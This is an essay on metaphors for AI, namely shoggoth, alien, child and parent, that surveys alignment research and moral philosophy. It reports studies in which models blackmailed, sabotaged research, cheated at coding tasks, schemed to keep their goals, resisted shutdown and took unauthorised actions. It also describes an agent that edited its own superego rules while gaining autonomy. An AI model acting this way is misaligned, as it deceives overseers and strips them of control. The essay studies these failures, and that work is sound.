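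The cartoon caught on among people who build these systems. A journalist writing in the *New York Times* saw it on the laptop of an AI executive, who called it "the most important meme in A.I." (excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *What is the Shoggoth?*, 2023). Farrell and Shalizi's *Behold the AI shoggoth* reports that when a pre-release version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the journalist Kevin Roose that it wanted to be free and alive, a friend in the industry congratulated him on "glimpsing the shoggoth".

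The actress and the masked shoggoth suggest different dangers. The actress has purposes of her own and can stop acting whenever she likes, while the shoggoth may have no plan at all. The actress example shows that a performer can differ from the part, but since she is human, it gives no reason to think the performer is strange.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe a rival picture that involves no performer. In their account, a network in pre-training learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. To do this well, it has to model the people and characters in them, including what they believe and want. Later training refines one character, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character.

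On this account, it makes sense to ask what the Assistant wants, just as one can ask what a character in a novel wants. It is unclear whether anything else in the network wants anything. On the masked-shoggoth view, the network has aims of its own and plays the Assistant to further them. On the "operating system" view, the network is like a simulation engine with no aims of its own, and the Assistant is like a person inside the simulation. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their model is and consider this an important open question.

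### Does human training make a human-like mind?

A language model runs on chips, its architecture is very different from a brain's, and its training resembles neither evolution nor the way a person learns. Developers trained it to sound human, and a system can learn to predict what drunk people will say without becoming drunk, so its human-sounding output is weak evidence that it thinks like a human.

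In his 2024 essay against analogies, Barnett takes the opposite view. He expects AIs to be "born directly into our society", to share many of our concepts because they learned from our writing, and to face constant inspection and selection by people who want AIs they can trust. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, its statement of how the model should act and why, similarly presents Claude as shaped by human civilisation, not as an outsider to it.

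Real aliens would presumably be strange because their history had nothing to do with ours. That reason doesn't apply to a model that learned from billions of human sentences. But Barnett's picture gives us more reason to expect AIs to share our concepts than our goals. A con artist shares all of his victim's concepts, and needs them to deceive him, but has different goals. Customers also select for AIs that seem trustworthy, and unless they can tell the difference, that isn't the same as selecting for AIs that are trustworthy.

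Researchers have trained models to write insecure code in response to simple requests, and found that the models then also expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. If a model's motives were thoroughly alien, we would have no particular reason to expect bad code and malice to go together. They do go together in people, because someone who secretly sabotages your code probably doesn't wish you well. Marks and colleagues' explanation is that training on an answer makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it.

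Two further results support their explanation. Training on the same insecure code doesn't make the model broadly malicious when the user's prompt explicitly asks for insecure code, because someone who writes bad code on request is only following instructions. And a model trained to use archaic names for birds later gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct for part of the nineteenth century.

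Some humanlike lapses are sillier. A Claude model running a small vending business promised to deliver a customer's order in person and said it was wearing a blazer and tie.

The Assistant could still be unsafe, since human writing contains plenty of villains. When the researchers started a private thought for Claude Opus 4 with words about not revealing "my secret goal of", the model completed it with "making paperclips". Making paperclips is the stock example of a misaligned AI's goal, and nothing in the model's training would have rewarded wanting to do it, so the researchers think the model borrowed the goal from writing about AI. Training a model on documents about itself can also change how it behaves. Researchers trained one model on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though it had seen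 no examples of Pangolin doing so. A constitution that describes Claude as part of human civilisation may therefore help make the Assistant act that way, whether or not the description fits the rest of the network.

A defender of the actress view can accept all these results, because a good actress playing a human would make the same associations. Behaviour that serves the performer's purposes but makes no sense for the character would distinguish the two views. Yudkowsky has suggested such a test for experiments in which Anthropic's models schemed to keep their current goals. If the scheming belongs to the role, he predicts, the model will notice only the opportunities that a scheming AI in a story would notice, whereas a real strategist underneath would also think of methods that nobody has written about. He suspected that the models were mostly playing a role, partly because one of the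 values they defended was concern for animals, whereas he would expect the network's own preferences to be "weirder and more alien".

Critics of the actress metaphor object that a language model produces text one small piece at a time, and that nothing in training it to predict the next piece seems to require a hidden planner with goals years away. A plan could carry over from one piece to the next, though some critics deny this, because these networks can reuse internal results that they computed for earlier text. A better reply to the objection is that developers now also reward models for completing long tasks, which favours models that act as if they want things. This is a reason to expect some goals to come from the training and not from any human character, but we can't infer from it how strange those goals would be.

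Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi reject the strangeness of the shoggoth for a different reason. They think language models are familiar monsters, like the much older markets and bureaucracies. This comparison fits better than the alien in one respect, because markets and language models both consist entirely of human contributions. But a market can ruin a town even if everyone in it is kind, so making a system from human contributions doesn't guarantee that it will show human concern.

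### Stories and evidence

The main argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is that AIs trained by anything like current methods will end up with preferences very different from ours, and will kill us as a side effect of pursuing them. It would have been hard to predict that evolution would produce humans who love ice cream, and they think it will be just as hard to predict what a trained AI will want once it has power.

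Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, object that this is storytelling where evidence is needed. The chapter that explains why AIs would be misaligned has about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens watching the Earth and over 1,400 words about an invented company, but almost no research on real models. They also support Barnett's earlier suggestion that training is more like learning within a single life than like evolution, because evolution can adjust only genes, whereas training directly adjusts every connection in a network. On this view, a model resembles a child who grows up believing that lending at interest is wrong because their culture teaches it.

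The book's online appendix does offer evidence for "alien drives". It lists six kinds of incident:

- Claude Opus 4 blackmailing and scheming
- several models choosing, in an invented scenario, to let a person die to preserve themselves
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating at coding tasks
- Grok calling itself "MechaHitler"
- ChatGPT becoming a flatterer after an update
- chatbots driving users into delusion

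The critics reply that all of these are human vices. Hitler, they point out, was a real person.

They are right about most of the list. Blackmail, flattery and cheating are good evidence that a model can behave badly, but no evidence that its mind is alien. The delusions are more interesting. Yudkowsky describes GPT-4o persuading people to ignore friends who begged them to sleep, as if it wanted them to stay deluded. But after it won over the manager of a large investment fund, it didn't ask him to spend his money on recruiting more victims, whereas a human cult leader would have. This looks like a preference about only the current conversation, which would be odd in a person. Or the model may have had no preference and simply continued each conversation in the way it had been going.

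Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the lack of sinister behaviour in everyday use by calling language models "noisy sources of evidence". They argue that developers trained a chatbot "over and over and over" until it said it was friendly, so its statement is weak evidence that it is. Barnett and his co-authors think the same reasoning could be used to dismiss anyone's good behaviour. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but we shouldn't believe that without specific evidence.

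A colleague is different because we know a great deal about colleagues in general, and nobody has trained this one to look generous. To see how much this matters, suppose we initially think a model is equally likely to have good goals or hidden bad ones. It would behave well in 99 conversations out of 100 if its goals were good, and in 95 if they were bad. One good conversation then raises the probability of good goals from 50% to only 51%. Passing a test that a good model would pass 99 times in 100, and a bad one just 20, would raise it to 83%.

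The critics can point to millions of ordinary conversations a day. These are good evidence of how models behave in the kinds of situation they already face, but poor evidence of how an AI would behave if it could take power and keep it. If each conversation were an independent test, 100 good ones would make good goals about 60 times as likely as bad ones. But they aren't independent if a model with bad goals behaves well whenever it has nothing to gain from misbehaving, because such a model would pass them all.

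The critics' remaining complaint is that the theory can't be tested. One commenter on their essay replied that the worst behaviours may not appear until systems are very capable, and that when researchers produce them earlier, people dismiss the experiments as artificial. Both points have some force, but if a theory treats good behaviour as concealment and bad behaviour as confirmation, neither kind of behaviour can test it. Yudkowsky's prediction about unoriginal scheming is more useful because it concerns models that researchers can study now.

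### Looking inside

A more direct approach is to look behind the mask, at the model's internals. Recent work counts against the strongest version of the alien view, in which nobody could understand what they found there.

A network's internal activity is a mass of numbers that means little on its own. Researchers use a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break it down into "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Some of these correspond to recognisable concepts, such as sarcasm. Marks and colleagues report that a sparse autoencoder trained on a network before it becomes a chatbot usually still works afterwards. So the later training seems to leave most concepts in place rather than replace them with a private code.

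Models' internal representations also look familiar. According to Marks and colleagues, models represent the Assistant using the same internal patterns they use for people and fictional characters. For example, some patterns become active when a model processes text about people being sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic. When researchers artificially activate one of these patterns, the Assistant starts to behave that way.

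But we can read a network's concepts without knowing its goals. A detective and a poisoner both have the concept of poison, and an AI that avoids harming people needs the concept of harm as much as one that seeks to harm them. To know a system's goals, we need to know how it uses its concepts when it chooses what to do. The experiments with sycophancy and secrecy come closer to showing this, because they show that a pattern can cause behaviour, but they don't show which patterns would guide a superintelligence in a situation that nobody has tested.

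A mind's legibility doesn't determine whether its goals are good, since many humans have had terrible goals despite being legible, and an illegible mind might be harmless. Legibility helps mainly because it lets us check something other than behaviour.

### Danger and respect

In *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (2024), Carlsmith argues that an alien mind could be dangerous to us and still deserve our respect. He worries that talk of AI as a tool or a competitor leaves out the possibility that it is a "fellow creature".

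His main example of the danger is Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska. Treadwell loved the bears and refused to use bear spray or put an electric fence around his camp. In 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend. One of the men who cleaned up the site said that Treadwell had acted as if he were working with "people wearing bear costumes".

Carlsmith thinks an AI's human-like appearance may hide something alien. Developers train AIs to seem human, and an AI might have reasons to seem more human, or more capable of suffering, than it is. Yet he thinks Timothy Treadwell, who lived among grizzly bears and was killed by one, was right to see them as fellow creatures. The danger a bear poses doesn't settle whether it can suffer, and a human murderer or an enemy soldier still matters morally. Treadwell could have protected himself with an electric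 fence and loved the bears just as much.

Carlsmith's advice is harder to follow when we don't know whether there is anyone there to respect. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, considers AIs that might be persons, with the same claim on us as any human, or might fall far short of that. If we deny such AIs full rights, we may be enslaving and killing people, possibly by the billion, but if we grant those rights, we may sacrifice real people for machines that feel nothing.

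Suppose there is a 15% chance that an AI is a person, and it costs $10 a month to run. Deleting it to pay for a streaming subscription would be like getting the subscription by rolling a six-sided die, knowing that a 1 would kill somebody nearby. But suppose a fire threatens six such AIs in one room and five humans in another, and we can save only one group. If the AIs have full rights, we should save them and let the humans die.

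One compromise is to count each AI as 15% of a person. The six AIs then count as 0.9 of a person, so we would save the five humans over them, but we would let the humans die to save 34 AIs. Schwitzgebel objects that if the AIs are persons, we have made them second-class citizens, and if they aren't, as is more likely, five people have died for nothing. He would rather avoid creating AIs whose status is unclear, though he admits this could rule out some of the most advanced projects.

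The dilemma already arises for AIs that resemble us, and it gets worse for what he calls divergent AI, which fits none of our usual categories. An AI might feel immense pleasure without being able to reason, or it might reason brilliantly and feel nothing, and theories of moral standing differ on which capacity matters. Another AI might split into a thousand copies one day and merge again the next. If each copy counted as a citizen with a vote, the AI could gain votes by splitting just before an election. Calling such an AI an alien fairly warns us that our categories may not fit, but it doesn't tell us what we owe the AI.

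### Terms with an alien

If AI is alien in the sense of being strange, its good behaviour is weak evidence of good goals, and training it to behave well isn't enough to align it. Developers would also have to examine how it makes decisions and test it in situations where hidden goals would visibly change its behaviour. They would have to check whether training in good character carries over to new situations.

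The metaphor also suggests negotiating, which people rarely consider doing with a tool. We wouldn't expect to rewrite the values of visiting aliens, so we would look for terms both sides could accept. The best time to agree on them would be before the aliens became stronger than us, and we would need some reason to think they would keep their word afterwards.

Testing an AI can interfere with negotiating with it. A common proposal is to test an advanced AI in an artificial environment that it takes for the real world. Schwitzgebel points out that, if the AI is a person, this looks like unethical deception and an invasion of its privacy. It could also undermine negotiations, because an AI that knew about such tests would have reason to suspect that any offer we made was another one. Developers could tell the AI that some situations will be tests, without saying which, much as shop assistants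 know that some customers are mystery shoppers. The AI might even agree to this, but its agreement would also be good behaviour that we had trained it to produce.

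## AI as our child

Visiting aliens would arrive with their values already formed. A child's values form partly at home, so people who call AI our child usually hope that we can still influence how it turns out. (Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, reverses the roles and makes humans the children.)

People use the metaphor to argue about how to raise an AI, when to loosen control over it and what we owe it. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. For example, parents still owe care to a child who turns out badly, and a perfectly behaved AI might feel nothing and need no care.

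### From Turing's pupil to AI parenting

In his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Alan Turing estimated that sixty people might need fifty years to program a machine that could pass for an adult in conversation. He suggested writing a simpler program that imitated a child's mind, and then educating it. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets. Turing wanted a quicker route to intelligence, not a way to make a machine kind. But he noticed that the teacher would often have very little idea what was going on inside the pupil, a difficulty that still matters for alignment.

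In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec describes intelligent machines as children that inherit our culture instead of our genes. He predicts that they will work for us for a time and then leave to seek their own fortunes, while humanity, their aged parent, will "silently fade away".

Recent proposals are mostly about upbringing. *Raise a child, not a god* (2025), a Manila Bulletin column, criticises companies for producing "adult" AIs by training them on vast amounts of text, then being shocked when they bluff. Children learn by trying things, making mistakes and being guided. Jerome Glenn, head of the Millennium Project, a futures think tank, compares today's specialised AI to small children, AI with general human abilities to teenagers, and superintelligence to adults.

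The most detailed proposal comes from Mossakowski and Grass (2026), a computer scientist and a philosopher, in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*. They use Sigmund Freud's division of the mind into the id (its drives), the superego (a conscience absorbed from parents and society) and the ego, which mediates between the two. In their account, a language model gets something like an id from the hatred and violence in human writing, and from subgoals such as self-preservation. Training on human ratings adds a weak superego, which 340 training examples were enough to remove in one experiment they cite.

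According to Mossakowski and Grass, current models lack a strong ego that could make good decisions when the rules don't cover a situation. They hope to develop one through "autonomy-supporting parenting". Developers would start with strong guidance and hand over decisions one area at a time. They would negotiate with the AI instead of commanding it, and aim for it to hold its values as its own. In practice, this would mean giving the AI's preferences some weight in its training rewards and discussing updates with it instead of just announcing a shutdown.

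They think this improves on Turing's idea of education, which they describe as only rewards and punishments. That is unfair to Turing, who wrote that rewards and punishments could be at best a part of teaching, and who also wanted to give the machine instructions in a symbolic language.

Freud's terms distinguish obeying a rule from caring about its purpose, but they don't help a developer work out which kind of training produces each. Mossakowski and Grass do say that, if the approach succeeds, AIs raised this way should cheat and deceive less, and should make better decisions in situations that neither their training nor their rules covered.

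### The detached lever

Yudkowsky's objection to raising an AI like a child, in *Detached Lever Fallacy* (Read the Sequences), takes its name from a scene in a science-fiction show he had only heard about. The heroes capture an alien ship that can pass through asteroids. They pry a lever off its bridge and install it in their own ship, which can then pass through asteroids too. In reality, the lever would do nothing without the machinery it used to control.

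Yudkowsky thinks kind parenting works only because of machinery the child already has. Human children tend to return kindness because millions of years of natural selection built machinery that responds to it. We overlook this machinery because every child has it, while upbringing differs between families and so seems to be the only cause of how children turn out. Upbringing can't make a fish a Mormon or educate a lizard, because neither animal has the machinery to respond to it.

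Even human minds do more than copy their input. Children who grow up hearing a mix of pidgins develop a full language, with a grammar that the adults around them never used. Soviet indoctrination, however, failed to produce selfless workers.

He adds that a conditional response takes more machinery than an unconditional one. An animal that grows thick fur only in the cold needs everything an always-furry animal needs, plus a way to sense cold and trigger the fur growth. So an AI that becomes kind only if its parents are kind should be harder to design than one that is kind regardless. A loving childhood will not change the goal of an AI designed only to maximise the number of paperclips.

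The child metaphor has a critical disanalogy, in Bartha's sense, because upbringing helps produce good values in children through something that an AI might not have.

Yudkowsky assumed, however, that programmers would have to build in any such machinery deliberately, crafting "line by line" the responses that make a teenager sullen. No one wrote such responses, but in 2025 Anthropic reported that models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed engineers, in fictional scenarios, to avoid being shut down. If Marks and colleagues are right that a language model learns to simulate human characters from human writing, the models learned some of this machinery from the text. Marks and colleagues therefore recommend adding admirable AI characters to the training data.

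Yudkowsky was right that a child's machinery matters, but it turned out that a model can acquire some of it without anyone knowing how it works. The model may still lack other parts, and the parts it has may not respond as a child's do.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had two models each read documents about a different set of intended values, then gave both the same lessons in how to behave. The models could still end up with different values. The effect of a lesson therefore depends on what the learner brings to it. With a language model, developers can at least choose much of that too.

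### Does taught character carry over?

Good values are of little use if a model shows them only in situations like the ones in training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether lessons in good conduct carry over to new situations, mostly using the older models Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. In their main tests, they gave a model tools in a fictional workplace and a goal that it could pursue by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

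They thought the models misbehaved because nearly all their safety training had consisted of ordinary chat. In other kinds of scenarios, a model seemed to treat the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and act as AIs in stories often do. Sonnet 4 was also more likely to sabotage research when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, apparently because it had learned good behavior more as a trait of Claude than as a general rule.

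The researchers compared several kinds of lesson. The amounts are in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads.

| What the model trained on | Tokens | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing temptations much like those in the tests | 30 million | 22% | 15% |
| Refusing similar temptations while reasoning about ethics | about 30 million | 22% | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | 22% | about 1% |
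| Advising users on the users' own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 22% | about 1% |
| Documents about Claude's constitution, and stories of well-behaved AIs | not comparable | 65% (blackmail only) | 19% |

The advice result is the most striking because in training the model only advised people who were tempted to break a rule or dodge oversight for some reasonable end. In the tests, it faced the temptation itself and had the tools to act on it. The quality of the advice mattered too. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate rose from about 1% to 19%.

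The stories also helped, though they had even less in common with the situations tested. Many were about ordinary difficult conversations in which an AI set boundaries or stayed calm, and none were specifically about blackmail. The improvements from the documents and stories also survived later reinforcement learning.

Training on situations like the tests reduced misbehavior on the tests but did not improve results on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Parents have a similar problem. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes a child whose parents punish it for stealing. The child learns some combination of "don't steal" and "don't get caught stealing". A model can also learn something narrower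 than either, such as not to steal in situations that resemble its training.

Lindsey (2026), whose team at Anthropic studies what happens inside models, is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, he writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some lessons carry over, and their own failed attempts are examples of what Lindsey describes. But his assessment is seven months more recent and draws on more capable models, so it is probably the better guide to what a developer should expect by default.

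Real incidents support the same conclusion. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) discusses cases in which Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during security tests. The models were deliberately run without their usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic blames the incidents partly on its own operational security, but also on the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. One of the models was Claude Mythos 5, and by then Anthropic had been using the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on its production models for months.

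Lessons may carry over best when developers already know which fault to correct. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods against ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. However, existing benchmarks could measure all ten faults, and a superintelligence might have faults that nobody has thought to measure.

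Some training methods that work on a model would be odd ways to treat a child. Kutasov and colleagues found that they could reduce misbehaviour further by telling the model to "stop at nothing" to achieve its goals and then training it on examples of good behaviour. The instruction encourages bad conduct, so the training has to counteract it more strongly. Developers should therefore choose methods by testing them, even when the idea comes from child-rearing.

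### When is an AI grown up?

Parents give children more freedom as they get older because skill, judgement and concern for others tend to develop together. Age is a good enough proxy for all three that the law can use it. We have no such proxy for AI. Glenn's scale, from small child to adult, measures only capability. If the orthogonality thesis is true, an AI could reach the top of this scale with terrible goals, and its capability would then be a reason for tighter control.

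Mossakowski and Grass propose a better criterion, under which an AI gains influence as it builds a record of developing cooperatively.

Mossakowski and Grass give the example of Cade, a system built on Claude that emailed them after they posted an early version of their paper online. Cade consists of four AI agents named after parts of the Freudian mind, including a "dream engine" and a superego that comments on the ego's plans. At first, a human operator had to approve everything Cade did in the outside world. Over about three months, Cade and the operator negotiated one freedom after another, until Cade was writing to strangers on its own. Mossakowski and Grass call this an initial proof of concept.

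Cade's case shows that an operator can loosen control in stages, but it is little evidence of whether Cade's values are good. Cade keeps a log of the times when its trained compliance conflicted with positions it had stated. It complied six times out of seven. Mossakowski and Grass suggest that such a log could be a first measure of ego strength. But an AI would do well on this measure by sticking to its positions against its training, as a stubborn teenager would, and that is an improvement only if the positions are better than the training. Cade also reports having cut more than 500 lines from its own superego. Revising one's conscience can be a sign of maturity or corruption in a person, and we would need to know what was in those lines to tell which this was.

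Even an excellent record has the same weakness as chatbots' good behaviour in everyday conversations, because it covers only situations that the AI has already faced. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could go rogue and succeed. Full autonomy would expose an AI to the dangerous inputs that effective supervision keeps away from it.

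Parents face a mild version of this problem when they first leave a teenager home alone. But they can start with a single weekend, and if it goes badly, they are still in charge afterward. Mossakowski and Grass argue similarly for giving AI autonomy gradually, since early failures would come while the AI is weak and people can recover. This works for an AI that makes honest mistakes, but not for one that behaves well only while it is weak, like Yudkowsky and Soares's young dragons.

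A track record is also evidence mainly about whoever earned it. The teenager who asks for the car keys is the same person the parents have known since birth, whereas AI developers keep replacing one model with another. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub (2025), thought most current models were "pretty well aligned". He would probably have chosen what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection over what a typical human would. He was still very worried about future models. These views are consistent, because Claude 3 Opus's good character is only limited evidence about a more capable successor with different training.

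Supervisors may also see less of models' reasoning as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Parents of teenagers may also see less of their children's thinking, but they don't usually rely on a written record of it.

Mossakowski and Grass argue that keeping control is even riskier than giving it up. They expect control to fail eventually, which may be right, and they fear that an AI that grows weary of being controlled will rebel. This fear again assumes that AI has a human trait without the cause that produced it, since humans evolved to resent captivity. A language model could have picked up that resentment from stories about rebellious robots, but then training on better stories might reduce it, as it reduced blackmail, and that would be a much smaller sacrifice than giving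 up control.

The child metaphor supports giving an AI freedoms that we can take back. If an AI such as Cade misuses its email account, its operator can close the account. But if we let a superintelligence control the computers it runs on, we might not be able to take that control back, so a good record with email shouldn't count for much when we decide whether to allow it.

### What makers owe

Schwitzgebel and his co-author Mara Garza think that if we created an AI that was like us socially and psychologically, we would owe it more than we owe to human strangers. Much like parents, we would be responsible for its existence and, to a large extent, for whether it was happy or miserable. They think it is "exactly backwards" to hold, as some people do, that an AI would have weaker moral claims on us because it owes us its existence.

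This rests on an earlier argument that such an AI could have full moral standing. The first premise is that if one being deserves less consideration than another, there must be some relevant difference between them. The second is that people could create AIs that do not differ from humans in any relevant way. So some possible AIs deserve the same consideration as humans. Most critics attack the second premise, for instance by saying that no AI could be conscious or creative. Schwitzgebel replies that they underestimate how varied future AIs could be. Being made by someone is not a relevant difference either, because otherwise parents could say that their children deserve less consideration for having been made by them.

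The analogy with parents is sound here because people who bring a dependent being into existence, and control how its life goes, have obligations to it that a passer-by doesn't. But the argument applies only to an AI that has moral standing, and behaving like a child isn't enough for that. Schwitzgebel imagines a robot guard in a shopping mall that greets customers by name. When someone attacks it with a crowbar, it falls to its knees and begs for help. He expects some people to be moved, but assumes that a robot built with roughly today's technology would fall far short of being a person. In harder cases we wouldn't know whether the robot was a person, which leads to his full rights dilemma.

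Unlike parents, the makers of an AI may be able to choose what it wants. They could then try to meet their obligations easily, by creating a being that likes nothing better than working for them. The philosopher Steve Petersen has defended creating such beings. He argues that if a robot with the moral standing of a person really loves doing laundry, then doing laundry is good for it and no one is forcing it. He adds that humans didn't choose the genes or upbringing that gave them their desires either.

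Schwitzgebel and Garza disagree. They imagine a conscious space probe whose designers have made it overjoyed to die on a mission into the sun. They think something has gone wrong if the probe has the moral standing of a person, even though it has no complaints. In their view, makers should design such an AI to appreciate its own worth and leave it free to explore other values and perhaps reject the ones it started with.

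A reader might find either position only partly right, because contentment counts for something. But a person's contentment normally reassures us that an arrangement is fair because the person could have objected. If an AI's makers have removed its ability to object, its contentment shows only that their design worked. We would worry about parents who raised a daughter to want nothing except to keep house for them, and her happiness wouldn't entirely remove that worry.

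However, the freedom Schwitzgebel and Garza ask for makes alignment harder, because an AI that is free to reject its values is free to reject the ones that keep us safe. Good parents accept this risk, but a grown child can't overpower everyone else. If we can't safely give a being the freedom we would owe it, we have a reason not to create it yet.

### AI as humanity's heir

Moravec thought our mind children would eventually replace us, and he was fairly cheerful about it. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, similarly argued in a 2023 talk on "AI succession" that AI will inevitably succeed humanity and that we should prepare for this instead of resisting it. He thinks we can choose to see such AIs as our offspring and take pride in them.

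Even if succession were inevitable, that wouldn't make it good. Parents are glad to leave the world to their children partly because they expect the children to enjoy it and to carry on some of what the parents cared about. A paperclip maximiser would do neither. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the phrase "a Disneyland without children" to describe a future full of technological marvels with nobody conscious left to benefit from them.

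Even if our AI heirs were conscious and had excellent values, they wouldn't need us to disappear, since children don't normally inherit by replacing healthy parents. Most of humanity also never agreed to have this child. A few companies are building it, and their pride in it wouldn't entitle them to give away everyone else's future.

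## AI as a parent and humans as its children

Reversing the child metaphor makes the AI the parent and us the weaker party, who have to live with whatever parent we get. Geoffrey Hinton hopes that we can build a parent who loves us. Ajeya Cotra's story of the eight-year-old heir shows how hard it would be to tell whether we had succeeded.

### Hinton's AI mothers

Hinton made his proposal in August 2025 at Ai4, a conference in Las Vegas. Rogelberg's *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (2025) quotes most of the argument, which goes roughly like this:

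1. Any smart AI agent will quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control.
2. Humans therefore can't stay safe by trying to dominate a superintelligence.
3. The only known case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.
4. So developers should build something like a maternal instinct into AI.

He has repeated it often since. In April 2026 he told a Toronto audience that we need to make AIs "care more about us than they do about themselves", according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*. He returned to the idea in a lecture in Vienna in October.

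Hinton presents the proposal tentatively. When a senator asked how a government might foster maternal instincts in AI, he answered, "We don't even know if it is possible" (Canadian Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology, *Evidence*, 2026). In Toronto he called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far". He has also called for a ban on developing superintelligence, and *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he joined 400 scientists in asking for a global body to contain AI. But he expects more powerful AI to come anyway because it is so useful, and the maternal instinct is his plan for that case.

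### Survival, control and the three-year-old

The first premise is the same as Omohundro's point about the anthill, that survival and resources help with almost any goal. Hinton concluded in September 2026 that an AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", as quoted in Ma's *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (2026).

But looking after humans is also a goal that requires survival and control. A mother has to stay alive to look after her baby, and she needs control of the front door and the medicine cabinet. So if Hinton's plan works, an AI with a maternal instinct would still pursue both subgoals, but for our sake. He seems to accept this, because he says that only caring AIs will protect us from rogue ones, and they could hardly do that without a lot of power.

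Hinton supports the second premise by comparing a superintelligence to an adult who controls a three-year-old by offering sweets. Fortune reported in March 2026 that he expects the idea of humans controlling AI to become irrelevant once superintelligence arrives. Such a loss of control is plausible for a system much cleverer than everyone and everything guarding it, but less plausible for earlier systems, which might help guard their successors.

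### Is the baby in control?

A crying baby gets its mother to respond. In an interview with Zhao (2025), Hinton said that a mother can't tolerate the sound of her baby crying, that hormones reward her for nurturing it, and that she genuinely cares.

When a baby screams at a vaccination, its mother holds it still. The baby can make her want to relieve its distress, but she decides what to do. It can't correct her, restrain her or switch her off, so it doesn't control her in the sense that controllability requires. Its crying influences her only as long as she cares about it.

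Hinton's third premise is therefore about alignment. It would be more accurate to say that a very capable being can look after a helpless one for years without exploiting it. That claim is true and is enough for his conclusion, but it doesn't imply that the baby has any authority.

There are other cases besides the baby. Shareholders direct managers who know the business far better than they do, and ministers with no scientific training run agencies full of scientists. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, in which a principal hires an agent who knows more and may want something else. Principals cope by auditing their agents, tying pay to results and firing people.

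Hinton rejects this model. He says we need AI mothers instead of AI assistants, because "an assistant is someone you can fire" and "you can't fire ..." (both quoted by Boran (2026), in *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*). That is an odd reason to recommend a guardian, but presumably he means that nobody could fire a superintelligence anyway, so a plan that relies on firing it will fail. He has a point, because shareholders keep control only with the help of auditors, judges and police who are about as clever as the managers, and a superintelligence would have no such equals unless we built them.

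Pets resemble babies more closely. A cat can get its owner out of bed at five in the morning, but the owner decides whether the cat breeds and often when it dies.

The clearest counterexamples are parasites. The rabies virus has no intelligence, yet it can make a dog bite. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the reed warblers' own eggs out of the nest, and the warblers then feed it until it is several times their size. In both cases the weaker party controls the stronger one by exploiting a flaw in how it works. We could hardly count on finding such a flaw in a superintelligence and keeping it there.

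The cuckoo also shows why relying on parental instinct is risky. The warblers respond to a gaping mouth and a begging call, and a cuckoo chick has both. An AI trained to care for whatever shows the signs of a happy human might likewise find something else that shows those signs more easily.

### What makes a mother care

Mothers care for their babies because they have brain circuits for it, not because they are more intelligent than the babies. Emotion Researcher's *Brain Circuits for Parental Behavior and Love* describes how damage to certain core brain regions makes rats and sheep lose interest in their young. Natural selection built these circuits through what biologists call kin selection, in which a gene that makes a mother feed her young tends to spread because the young often carry it too.

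An AI has no hormones and shares no genes with us, which is a critical difference from human parents if anyone expects maternal care to appear by itself. Hinton doesn't, so for him the question is whether something else could produce that care. Adoptive parents give some encouragement because they often love children who carry none of their genes, but kin selection shaped the brains that make this love possible.

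Even evolved parental care has limits. The biologist Robert Trivers pointed out in 1974 that a mother is equally related to all her offspring, while each of them is fully related to itself and at most half related to its siblings. Suppose a meal would give an older chick 6 units of benefit and its younger full sibling 10. The mother's genes benefit most if she feeds the younger chick, but the older chick's genes benefit most if it takes the meal, because its sibling's 10 units count as only 5 for it. Trivers called this parent-offspring conflict. In humans it begins in pregnancy, when the mother's body has to keep some resources for itself, and in many species a parent will abandon its young if it can reproduce more successfully by breeding again.

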